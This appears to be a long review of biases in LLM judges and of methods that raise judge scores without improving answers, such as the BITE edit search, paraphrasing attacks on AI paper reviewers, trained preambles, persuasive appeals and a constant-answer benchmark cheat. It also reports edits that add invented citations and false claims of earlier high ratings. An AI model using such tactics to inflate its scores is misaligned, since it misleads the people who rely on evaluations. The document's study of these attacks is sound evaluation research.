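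The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown every time for mathematics. For creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4 had no net preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Each result is based on 20 judgments, but the pattern makes sense because headings and bullets suit a worked solution better than a story.

The length results are less secure. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which chance could produce, and in 16 of the pairs the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Larger studies don't all find a length preference, either. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges, with about 541,000 judgments, in which every judge's length preference was negligible. All five of Soumik's judges did favour length when it was useful. Given a complete text and the same text cut to about 40%, they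 chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases.

### What the debiasing prompts achieved

Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. A combined procedure added a five-part rubric and judged each pair in both orders. It was less effective against the markdown preference, which rose slightly in Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.68 to 0.73. Neither procedure reliably reduced the length preference, and GPT-4o, which had almost no length preference at the start, developed a clear one under both procedures.

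The same combined procedure nevertheless improved agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik therefore recommends it for some judges. But Claude Sonnet 4's preferences for markdown and length also increased, so better agreement with people is not evidence that a prompt has removed a style bias.

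The best procedure also depends on the test. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other often only looks better. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. The combined procedure lowered Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, probably because every LLMBar pair has a winner, but the procedure records a tie when the judge picks different answers in the two orders.

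### Pairwise comparison and single-answer grading

Style affects verdicts more when a judge compares two answers than when it grades each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the loser to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewriting reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, and in about 9% when it graded each separately from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had nearly equal effects, and judges with 70 billion parameters did no better than judges with 3 billion.

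The rewriting model, o3-mini, may have improved some of the weaker answers as well as restyling them, so not every reversal is necessarily a mistake. But that affects both methods and can't easily explain a fourfold difference. The coarseness of separate grades is a better explanation for part of the gap. On another set of pairs, where both answers followed all the instructions, Tripathi and colleagues found that judges gave identical grades in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Identical grades are correct when the answers are equally good, but with coarse grades, answers that differ in quality can also get the same grade.

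Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *The Comparative Trap*. They compared the methods on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge | LLMBar, separate grades | LLMBar, pairwise | MT-Bench, separate grades | MT-Bench, pairwise |
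|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

In pairwise comparison, GPT-3.5 did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, so the answers' surface qualities misled it. For GPT-4o, the difference between pairwise comparison and single-answer grading shrinks to two points. On ordinary pairs, pairwise comparison is more accurate with every judge. Ties account for some of that advantage, but it remained on a separate set of 358 pairs without ties, where GPT-4o matched the label 93.9% of the time with pairwise comparison and 90.2% with single-answer grading. Switching a benchmark to single-answer grading would therefore make it harder to game but worse at ranking honest answers.

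### Where the preferences come from

Jeong and colleagues propose that comparing two answers directly draws the judge's attention to their most visible differences, as it can with people choosing between two options. In one case they give, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists a dozen or so applications. GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth when it compared the two, but when it examined each answer on its own, it flagged that the list didn't give the single example the user wanted.

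Two findings support this explanation. The researchers read the judge's reasoning behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the worse answer's flaws. They also tested a remedy in which the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then compares them using both analyses. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%. Accuracy reached only 37.6% when the judge wrote separate analyses with both answers in view, so the gain came from hiding the other answer rather than from the extra writing. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the remedy, which suggests that the problem affects stronger judges less.

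Salience explains why comparison magnifies a preference for markdown or length, but not where the preference comes from. Judges may absorb it from people when developers train them on human preferences. Wu and Aji found that crowd workers and experts also favoured longer answers, though less than GPT-4 did. Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes with predictors that used only the surface form of the two answers. The predictors may have succeeded partly because better answers also look different. Ye and colleagues likewise suggest that judges inherit people's emotional reactions, but they base this on an analogy with psychology and don't test it.

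Inheritance can't fully explain judges' preferences, because they are often stronger than people's, or different. Soumik's annotators were nearly indifferent to markdown, and the experts in Wu and Aji's study barely penalised the grammatical errors that GPT-4 penalised heavily. Training could exaggerate a slight human preference. Testing this would require comparing the same model's judgments before and after preference training, which none of these studies does.

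Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Ye and colleagues compared the grade a model gave its own answers with the grade other models gave the same answers. Five of six models graded their own answers 4% to 9% higher than the others did, while ChatGPT graded its own 17% lower. The higher grades could reflect general leniency, because a model that gives everyone high grades would also appear to favour itself. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of style. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 wrote all the answers, but Claude-1 ranked their faults in nearly the same order as GPT-4 did, so a liking for its own text is unlikely to explain GPT-4's preferences there. Both judges may still have favoured a style that most chat models share.

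Finally, some of the preference comes from the question judges are asked. Wu and Aji link the preference for length to prompts that ask about the level of detail, and their results support this. When they asked GPT-4 about helpfulness and accuracy separately, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 375 points for helpfulness and 42 for accuracy. But a narrower question doesn't always remove the preference. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to consider only whether an answer followed the formatting instructions and to disregard its length, and in pairwise comparison the judges still favoured wordier answers that followed the instructions no better.

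## Raising scores by prompting and rewriting

Some methods raise a model's judge score by adding instructions to the prompt or editing the finished answers. They don't change the model's *weights*, the numbers in which training stores what it has learned, so the higher scores can't come from greater capability. But the answers may still have improved, because the right instruction can bring out knowledge or care that a model doesn't show by default. A study therefore needs good checks that the substance of the answers stayed the same before it can attribute the higher scores to style.

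### Asking for more detail

Dubois and colleagues ran six models on AlpacaEval with their usual prompts, with an instruction to give as much detail as possible, and with an instruction to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information. The table shows the win rates before any length correction.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
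| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The benchmark's baseline is GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers, so the first row compares the model with itself. One sentence in the prompt changed its win rate by up to 41 points, more than its 32-point lead over Mixtral at standard length.

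Telling a model to give detailed answers can also reverse a ranking. At standard length, Claude 2.1 scores 2.6 points below Mixtral. When told to be detailed, it scores 6.1 points above the standard Mixtral and passes the concise version of GPT-4 Turbo. The order hardly changes when every model gets the same instruction, so the distortion is worst when only some developers use it.

Dubois and colleagues didn't test whether the detailed answers were better. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and some users would want the extra material, so the experiment doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. Their objection is that people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, not of models combined with prompts.

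### Rewriting with the judge's feedback

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the writer responds to the judge's feedback rather than following a fixed instruction. GPT-3.5 played both roles, starting with 23 college application essays written by people. The judge graded each essay out of 10 and commented on it, then the writer revised it, and this cycle ran five times. Three people also graded each version using the same criteria, without seeing the earlier drafts.

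The judge's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller, and the human grades rose in the later rounds too. The inflation also depended on the judge seeing the earlier exchange. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave grades close to the human ones. Benchmark judges normally read each answer afresh, so this kind of inflation wouldn't affect their scores. To raise a benchmark score, a rewriting method has to find changes that are rewarded by a judge that hasn't seen the earlier versions.

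### Learning which edits pay

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built a method of this kind, BITE, in *Turning Bias into Bugs*. It needs only the judge's scores, not its weights. It chooses from eight kinds of edit based on known judge biases, such as adding markdown, emoji, redundant sentences or a cheerful tone.

In each round, BITE takes one of the best versions of an answer so far and predicts how much each kind of edit would raise its score. It adds a bonus for edits it has rarely tried and chooses the edit with the highest total. A helper model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and BITE updates its predictions. The bonus leads BITE to try many kinds of edits at first and rely on the successful ones later. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after a gambler who must find the best slot machine while paying to play. BITE runs for 25 rounds per answer and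 keeps the version with the highest score.

Yang and colleagues tested BITE on questions from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto. The average gain ranged from 1.35 points with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 2.01 with Qwen3-235B. These averages appear to combine single-answer grades from 1 to 9 with pairwise results on narrower scales, so the separate figures are more informative. In single-answer grading, the average grade rose from 6.4 to 8.5 on AlpacaEval and from 6.1 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard-Auto. In pairwise comparison with GPT-4o's answers on AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from about 9% to 63%, counting ties as half a win.

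Three controls show where the gains come from. The first is a single plain rewrite for clarity. The second repeats plain rewriting for 25 rounds and keeps the best versions, as BITE does. The third uses BITE's edits but picks them at random. The table shows the average gain in single-answer grading for factual and open-ended questions separately.

| Method | AlpacaEval, factual | AlpacaEval, open-ended | Arena-Hard, factual | Arena-Hard, open-ended |
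|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain rewrite | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Repeated plain rewrites | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Random edits | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| BITE | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

Random edits achieve at least 95% of BITE's gain in every column, so the learning contributes very little. The gain comes mainly from the set of edits and from keeping whichever version scores best. BITE's final answer won or tied against the random version in 91% of direct comparisons, but the number of ties is unknown, and the average difference was only about 0.1 points.

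A single plain rewrite achieves about half of BITE's gain. Some of that half may be deserved, because the starting answers evidently had room for improvement and the rewriting prompt allowed better explanations as well as better phrasing. BITE's gains are larger on factual questions, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that style distorts judgments of correctness. But the plain rewrites also gain more on factual questions, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct before and after rewriting.

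### How much of the gain is luck

A judge's grades vary from run to run, so the highest of 25 grades will usually be higher than the first, even if all the versions are equally good. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) measured this variation by having judges grade each answer ten times. At least one grade in five differed from the answer's most common grade.

Suppose that a tenth of grades are one point too high and a tenth are one point too low. The chance of getting at least one high grade in 25 tries is

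$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93.$$

The best grade would then be about 0.9 points above the first on average, and strictly higher in about 84% of cases, even if the judge had no bias. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the edited answer scores strictly higher than the original. They report success rates above 65%, but noise in the judge's scores could produce such a rate on its own.

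The amount of noise depends on the judge and its settings. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, traced 38% to 100% of the variation between runs to *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, this kind of noise mostly disappears. But a judge's scores may still shift erratically with small changes in wording, and a search will keep the wordings that happen to score well.

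BITE's controls suggest that luck explains only part of the gain. A single rewrite gets only one try, so luck can help it little, yet it raised grades by 0.9 to 2.2 points. BITE also beat repeated plain rewriting by 0.6 to 1.0 points when both had the same number of tries. That difference is a better estimate of the stylistic edits' effect than the full gain of two points or more.

The test of transfer between judges is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues took answers that had succeeded against one judge and gave them to the other four, where success rates were low. They conclude that each judge has its own weaknesses. A separate analysis of style features supports this, since two judges favoured special characters and two penalised them. But luck would also produce low transfer, because a second judge wouldn't repeat the first one's lucky grade. The original judge's 100% success rate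 doesn't rule out luck, since the test included only attacks that had already succeeded. Grading the same answers again with the original judge would have shown how many successes were luck.

Judges also disagree when nobody is attacking them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that at temperature 1, judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with one another 76%.

Randomly varying the wording of the judge's prompt between rounds cut BITE's gain from 3.11 to 1.77 points. Extra randomness should raise the best of 25 grades, so BITE was probably exploiting a real weakness in the judge, stable quirks in how it responded to one particular prompt.

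### Whether the meaning stayed the same

Yang and colleagues used other models rather than a systematic human study to check whether BITE's edits preserved meaning. GPT-5 rated each kind of edit on a scale from −1 to 1. Bullet points, redundant sentences and conversion to a structured data format each got 1.000, a cheerful tone got 0.887, and an added citation got 0.717. The final answers had an average similarity of just over 0.9 to the originals, as measured by a program that compares the overall meaning of texts, but such a measure can miss a changed number or a dropped "not".

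Citations got a low rating because the helper model invented them. Another edit adds a claim that earlier evaluators rated the answer highly. Both edits add false content, which changes the answer's substance as well as its style, so BITE is not a pure test of style. Any extra points are still undeserved, because neither edit makes the answer better.

The researchers also applied style control, a statistical correction that subtracts the part of a score predicted by simple features such as length and headers. In single-answer grading, the edited answers' lead stayed at 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and fell from 2.4 to 2.2 on Arena-Hard-Auto. A more flexible correction with 18 features did no better. Yang and colleagues infer that BITE exploits subtler preferences. That may be right, but the correction would also fail to remove gains from added content or lucky grades.

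A cruder defence, in which a helper model stripped the stylistic elements from all the answers before grading, worked much better. It cut the lead to 0.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.1 on Arena-Hard-Auto. Improvements in substance should mostly have survived the stripping, so this is good evidence that BITE's edits didn't improve the answers much. But because the judge graded the stripped answers afresh, the result doesn't show how much of the original lead came from style and how much from luck.

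Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a better-controlled test on AI reviewers of scientific papers. A model repeatedly reworded a paper's abstract, guided by the scores of earlier versions, and left the rest of the paper unchanged. Each version's score was the average of eight reviews, which reduces the role of luck. Scores for papers formatted for the ICLR conference rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4 on a ten-point scale, depending on which model did the rewording. With the same number of rewordings but no feedback, scores reached only 4.6.

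Kaneko also had three doctoral students compare 64 reworded abstracts with the originals. Their average ratings for preserved meaning were 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. Unlike BITE's gains, a good part of the gains from rewording carried over to other models. Across five conferences, the average score rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5 when the final reviewer was the model whose scores had guided the rewording, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 when it was a different model.

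In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took maths solutions with deliberate errors and added a persuasive sentence, such as a claim that an expert had validated the work. They left the solutions themselves unchanged, so any increase in grade was undeserved. All 14 judges they tested were susceptible, but the effects were modest. The largest average increase was about 8%, and GPT-4o's grades rose by at most 4.2%. A claim that most people agreed with the solution, which resembles one of BITE's edits, raised the average grade in only 11 of 24 combinations of judge and test. Appeals of this kind probably account for little of BITE's gain.

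### Training a model to write preambles

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes the instructions instead of the finished answers. The researchers trained a small model to write a *preamble*, a set of instructions placed before the question, for another model whose weights stayed frozen. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from scores rather than from examples to copy. During training, the small model wrote two preambles for each question, and the frozen model answered once with each. A judge, Command R+, graded both answers out of 10 without seeing the preambles. The training then made the small model more likely to write preambles like the one that led to the higher score.

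The researchers then tested the preambles on MT-Bench, with questions from outside the training set. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Answering model | Without preambles | With preambles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 0.16 |

These gains are smaller than BITE's but harder to attribute to luck, because the small model wrote its preambles for the test questions without seeing any scores for them. Only the Llama result is doubtful, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.59. Lengthening the finished answers raised the two Command models' scores by only 0.03 points or less and lowered Llama's by 0.17, which fits the earlier evidence that padding has little effect in single-answer grading.

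The preambles also raised scores from judges that were not used in training. Command R7B's score rose by 0.49 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge, 0.42 with Claude Haiku and 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini. Preambles trained for one answering model usually raised another's scores too, though those trained for Llama raised Command R7B's by only 0.11 points. On Arena-Hard-Auto, Command R7B's score out of 100 rose from 58.3 to 61.8 with the training judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, it rose from 27.6 to 28.8, which is within the variation between runs.

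Of these studies, the one by Alazraki and colleagues checked most directly whether the answers themselves improved. They compared the final answers to the maths and reasoning questions with the known solutions. Averaged over the three models, 45.9% were correct without preambles and 44.2% with them. People also graded all of Command R7B's answers without knowing which were written with preambles. Their average grade was 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them, while the judge's average rose by 0.64.

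The accuracy check is especially relevant because maths, coding and reasoning account for about 95% of Command R7B's gain. Its maths score rose from 3.43 to 6.51, even though the judge had reference solutions for the maths questions and so could spot a wrong result. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judge rewarded the layout of the new answers, with the reasoning in separate paragraphs under explanatory headings.

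This evidence has two gaps. The accuracy figures combine three models, so they could hide a real improvement in Command R7B, whose maths score rose most. The human grades cover that model, but only as an average over all subjects, and 240 ratings per version are too few to rule out a small improvement. Even so, neither check shows an improvement nearly as large as the one in the judge's scores.

The preambles don't have to be sensible advice to raise scores. Those for the Command models read like exam tips about structure and tone, but many of those for Llama repeat the same phrases with no clear meaning. The answers don't have to make sense either. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program that gives every question the same irrelevant answer can score 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench and match the top-ranked models on Arena-Hard-Auto.

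## Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers

Unlike prompting and rewriting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a higher judge score afterwards could come from better style, greater capability or both. *Imitation fine-tuning* trains a weaker model further on a stronger model's answers. In 2023, it raised judge scores quickly and cheaply, while ground-truth scores rose slowly, stayed flat or fell. Since 2025, training on a stronger model's written-out reasoning has raised ground-truth scores a great deal, so the method can improve capability as well as style.

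For a prompt $x$ and the stronger model's answer $y$, training adjusts the weaker model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the weaker model gives that token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. A bullet mark counts as much as a date. Habits such as opening with an overview and continuing with a list recur in thousands of training answers, while most facts appear in only a few. That is a reason to expect a model to pick up the habits first.

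### The Vicuna and Alpaca comparison

Zheng and colleagues tested several fine-tuned versions of LLaMA on MT-Bench, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers include popular misconceptions. One of them, Alpaca, was fine-tuned on 52,000 short instructions with answers. Another, Vicuna, was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. The researchers made three versions of Vicuna's training data. The full set has 257,000 conversation segments, and the "single" set keeps only the first turn of each conversation. For the "selected" set, they grouped GPT-4 conversations of at least three turns into 3,000 clusters and kept the most central example of each.

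| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MT-Bench | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 2.74 | 35.2 | 22% |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4M | 4.54 | 40.1 | 26% |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8M | 5.95 | 37.3 | 32% |
| Vicuna-7B (single) | 184M | 6.04 | 44.1 | 30% |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370M | 6.00 | 47.1 | 32% |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 2.61 | 47.0 | 26% |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4M | 4.53 | 48.1 | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B (all) | 370M | 6.39 | 52.1 | 35% |

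The selected set has 1.3% of the full set's tokens. As a share of the full set's gain, it achieved

$$\frac{5.95-2.74}{6.00-2.74} \approx 98\% \text{ on MT-Bench}, \qquad \frac{37.3-35.2}{47.1-35.2} \approx 18\% \text{ on MMLU}.$$

The two benchmarks also rank the two small datasets differently. Alpaca-7B scores 1.41 points below the selected Vicuna on MT-Bench but 2.8 points above it on MMLU. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B leads LLaMA-7B by 11.8 points on MMLU but trails it slightly on MT-Bench.

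The selected and full sets differ in more than size. GPT-4 wrote all the answers in the selected set and also graded MT-Bench, so those answers may have been better, or their style may have suited the judge. The selected run also made five passes over its data instead of three, but it still processed only about 24 million tokens in training, compared with 1.1 billion for the full run. Training on long conversations doesn't seem to explain the result, because the model trained on the single-turn set did just as well on MT-Bench, which has two turns.

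Length probably explains part of Alpaca's low judge score. Its training answers average 65 tokens, while those in the selected set average 343. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 heavily penalised short answers, although a 65-token answer usually also contains less information.

On TruthfulQA, however, where no judge's opinion was involved, 3,000 conversations produced the whole gain, from 22% to 32%. The selected run therefore changed more than style. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn an assistant's caution about popular myths from a few thousand examples, since this requires changing habits more than learning new facts. The run's 2.1-point gain on MMLU is also probably real, because the test has so many questions that the sampling error is only about 0.4 points.

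Imitation brought Vicuna-13B closest to its teacher, GPT-3.5, in subjects where errors are hardest to check. In comparisons among six models, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of the time on humanities questions, close to GPT-3.5's 53.8%. In mathematics it won 18.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for GPT-3.5.

### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested imitation on three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. Training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

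About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings were similar but favored ChatGPT slightly more, so human readers made the same error. The prompts included no coding or non-English requests, because crowd workers can't review them reliably. Running the program would have exposed wrong answers to coding questions.

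To measure style, Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to each prompt, which gives a rough ceiling.

| Feature | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
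| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model had fully picked up the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, and its use of lists had almost reached the ceiling by 150 million. One printed example is a question about how two reinforcement learning methods differ. ChatGPT and the imitation model both answer with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct while the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

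But fine-tuning on the broad ChatGPT data left accuracy flat or lowered it on MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test) and Natural Questions (factual questions with short answers). The researchers also built a targeted dataset by giving ChatGPT sample questions in the style of Natural Questions and asking for 6,000 more with brief answers. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

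| Base model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation improves a model's performance on tasks the imitation data covers well and does little for others, and that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous dataset or a better base model. GPT-4's ratings of the imitation models rose as the base model grew from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, but stayed roughly flat as the imitation data grew.

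The fall on Natural Questions may exaggerate how much the models forgot. The test uses exact matching, so a correct name inside a chatty sentence can count as wrong, and training on conversations encourages chatty sentences. Models trained on the targeted data had an advantage because its answers were only a few words long. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falls to a mismatch between conversational training and the tests. Style can affect scores on ground-truth benchmarks too, and here the style that earned higher ratings from the judge may have lowered measured accuracy.

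### Why one study found MMLU rising and the other didn't

Zheng et al. and Gudibande et al. both fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on ShareGPT conversations. As the amount of training data grew, the model's MMLU score rose by 12 points in Zheng et al.'s study but did not improve in Gudibande et al.'s. The two studies' largest runs differed in several ways.

| | Vicuna-7B (all) | Largest imitation run |
|---|---|---|
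| Sources | ShareGPT only | ShareGPT, research collection, Discord |
| Tokens | 370M | 150M |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 |
| Tokens read in training | 1.1 billion | 150M |
| Sequences per update | 128 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.002, rescaled by the size of each weight |

The sevenfold difference in tokens read may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Alpaca-7B gained 4.9 points on MMLU from a dataset of 4.4 million tokens. The kind of data must matter as well, and Alpaca's short answers to separate tasks are closer to an exam than long conversations are. Neither study measured whether the fuller ShareGPT set contained more exam-like questions, but if it did, we would expect a rise on MMLU from Gudibande and colleagues' finding about targeted data.

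The training schedule may also have mattered. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and too high a rate can damage what a model already knows. The two rates in the table aren't directly comparable because of the rescaling. Gudibande and colleagues raised theirs gradually over the first 1,000 updates. At their batch size, 20 million tokens provide about 300 updates and 150 million about 2,300. If they used the same schedule throughout, the runs with more data also trained at higher rates, and the harm from a high rate could have hidden a benefit from the data. Training each setup on the other's dataset would test these explanations.

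Even with the 12-point rise, fine-tuning seems more likely to have helped Vicuna 7B use knowledge it already had than to have taught it many new facts. LLaMA had already been trained on a trillion tokens, and the full ShareGPT set adds less than 0.04% to that. Across the studies, judge scores hardly depended on the amount of conversation data once a model had been trained on a few million tokens of it.

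### Whether following instructions is a real gain

Turning a base model into an assistant that follows instructions makes it more useful, whatever its MMLU score. When LLaMA-13B answered a request for three examples with three nearly identical lines, it failed to do what the user asked, which is a failure of substance. Gudibande and colleagues accept that imitation improves instruction-following, and they found that copying ChatGPT's refusals made their models much less toxic.

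DeepSeek's reasoning models are a later example with an objective check. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero and an early version of R1. R1-Zero learned by trial and error on problems with known answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned the early version of R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

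| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 53.6 | 77.0 |
| IFEval (programs check whether instructions were followed) | 46.6% | 71.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% |

The judge's preference for the early R1 was reasonable, because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the early R1 followed instructions better on IFEval. But R1-Zero was better at mathematics, so using the Arena-Hard scores to measure mathematical ability would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

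The reply is weaker for comparisons between models that already behave as assistants. Vicuna-7B scores 5.95 on MT-Bench when trained on the selected set and 6.00 when trained on everything, despite a gap of nearly 10 points on MMLU. This near-tie is better evidence that the judge's scores had stopped tracking capability than the jump from 2.74 to 5.95, which may be mostly deserved. It still doesn't prove that style inflated the scores, because many MT-Bench questions may not need the knowledge that MMLU tests.

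### Ten high-scoring answers

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (October 2025) avoids this problem by starting from a model that already follows instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gao, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 142 questions and kept the 50 questions whose answers scored best. They fine-tuned Llama on some of those answers and tested it on the other 92 questions. "Biased" answers are versions that GPT-4o rewrote to add a feature known to sway judges, such as extra length or an appeal to authority, and that still scored at least 9 out of 10.

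| Fine-tuning data | Score from GPT-4o | Score from JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 unaltered answers | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 50 unaltered answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 10 biased answers | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,050 ordinary Alpaca examples | 8.73 | 7.78 |

Fine-tuning on ten answers raised GPT-4o's average grade by 0.79 points, and another 40 answers added almost nothing. A model can't learn much about 92 other questions from ten examples, so the gain must come mainly from a change in how it answers. That change could still include substance, such as addressing the question more directly.

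GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results. JudgeLM, a smaller model trained specifically to grade, gave the ten-answer model only 0.23 points more than the original. Gao and colleagues report no margins of error. If individual grades had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of 92 grades would have a standard error of about 0.22, so chance could easily explain JudgeLM's increase but not GPT-4o's. JudgeLM gave higher grades to the model trained on ten biased answers than to the one trained on ten unaltered answers, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Much of the benefit therefore depended on the judge.

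The Alpaca row weakens the idea that the ten answers were special. Fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca examples, which nobody had chosen for high scores, produced 85% of the same gain with GPT-4o as the judge. Those examples are also short, so a preference for length can't easily explain the gain. The original model's answers may have had some trait that lowered GPT-4o's scores, and almost any fine-tuning may have removed it.

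Gao and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both have answer keys, but the study reports only judge scores for them, and none for the original Llama. The study shows that fine-tuning on very little data can raise a judge score, but not whether the answers became more accurate.

### The claim that fine-tuning teaches only format

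*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. This would explain how a few examples could be enough to make a good assistant.

To test the hypothesis, researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums, wikiHow and the researchers themselves, so LIMA was not imitating a stronger model. The researchers wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases and equal to or better than Google's Bard in 58%. Ratings by GPT-4 were largely similar. Of 50 LIMA answers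 examined more closely, 88% met the requirements of the prompt.

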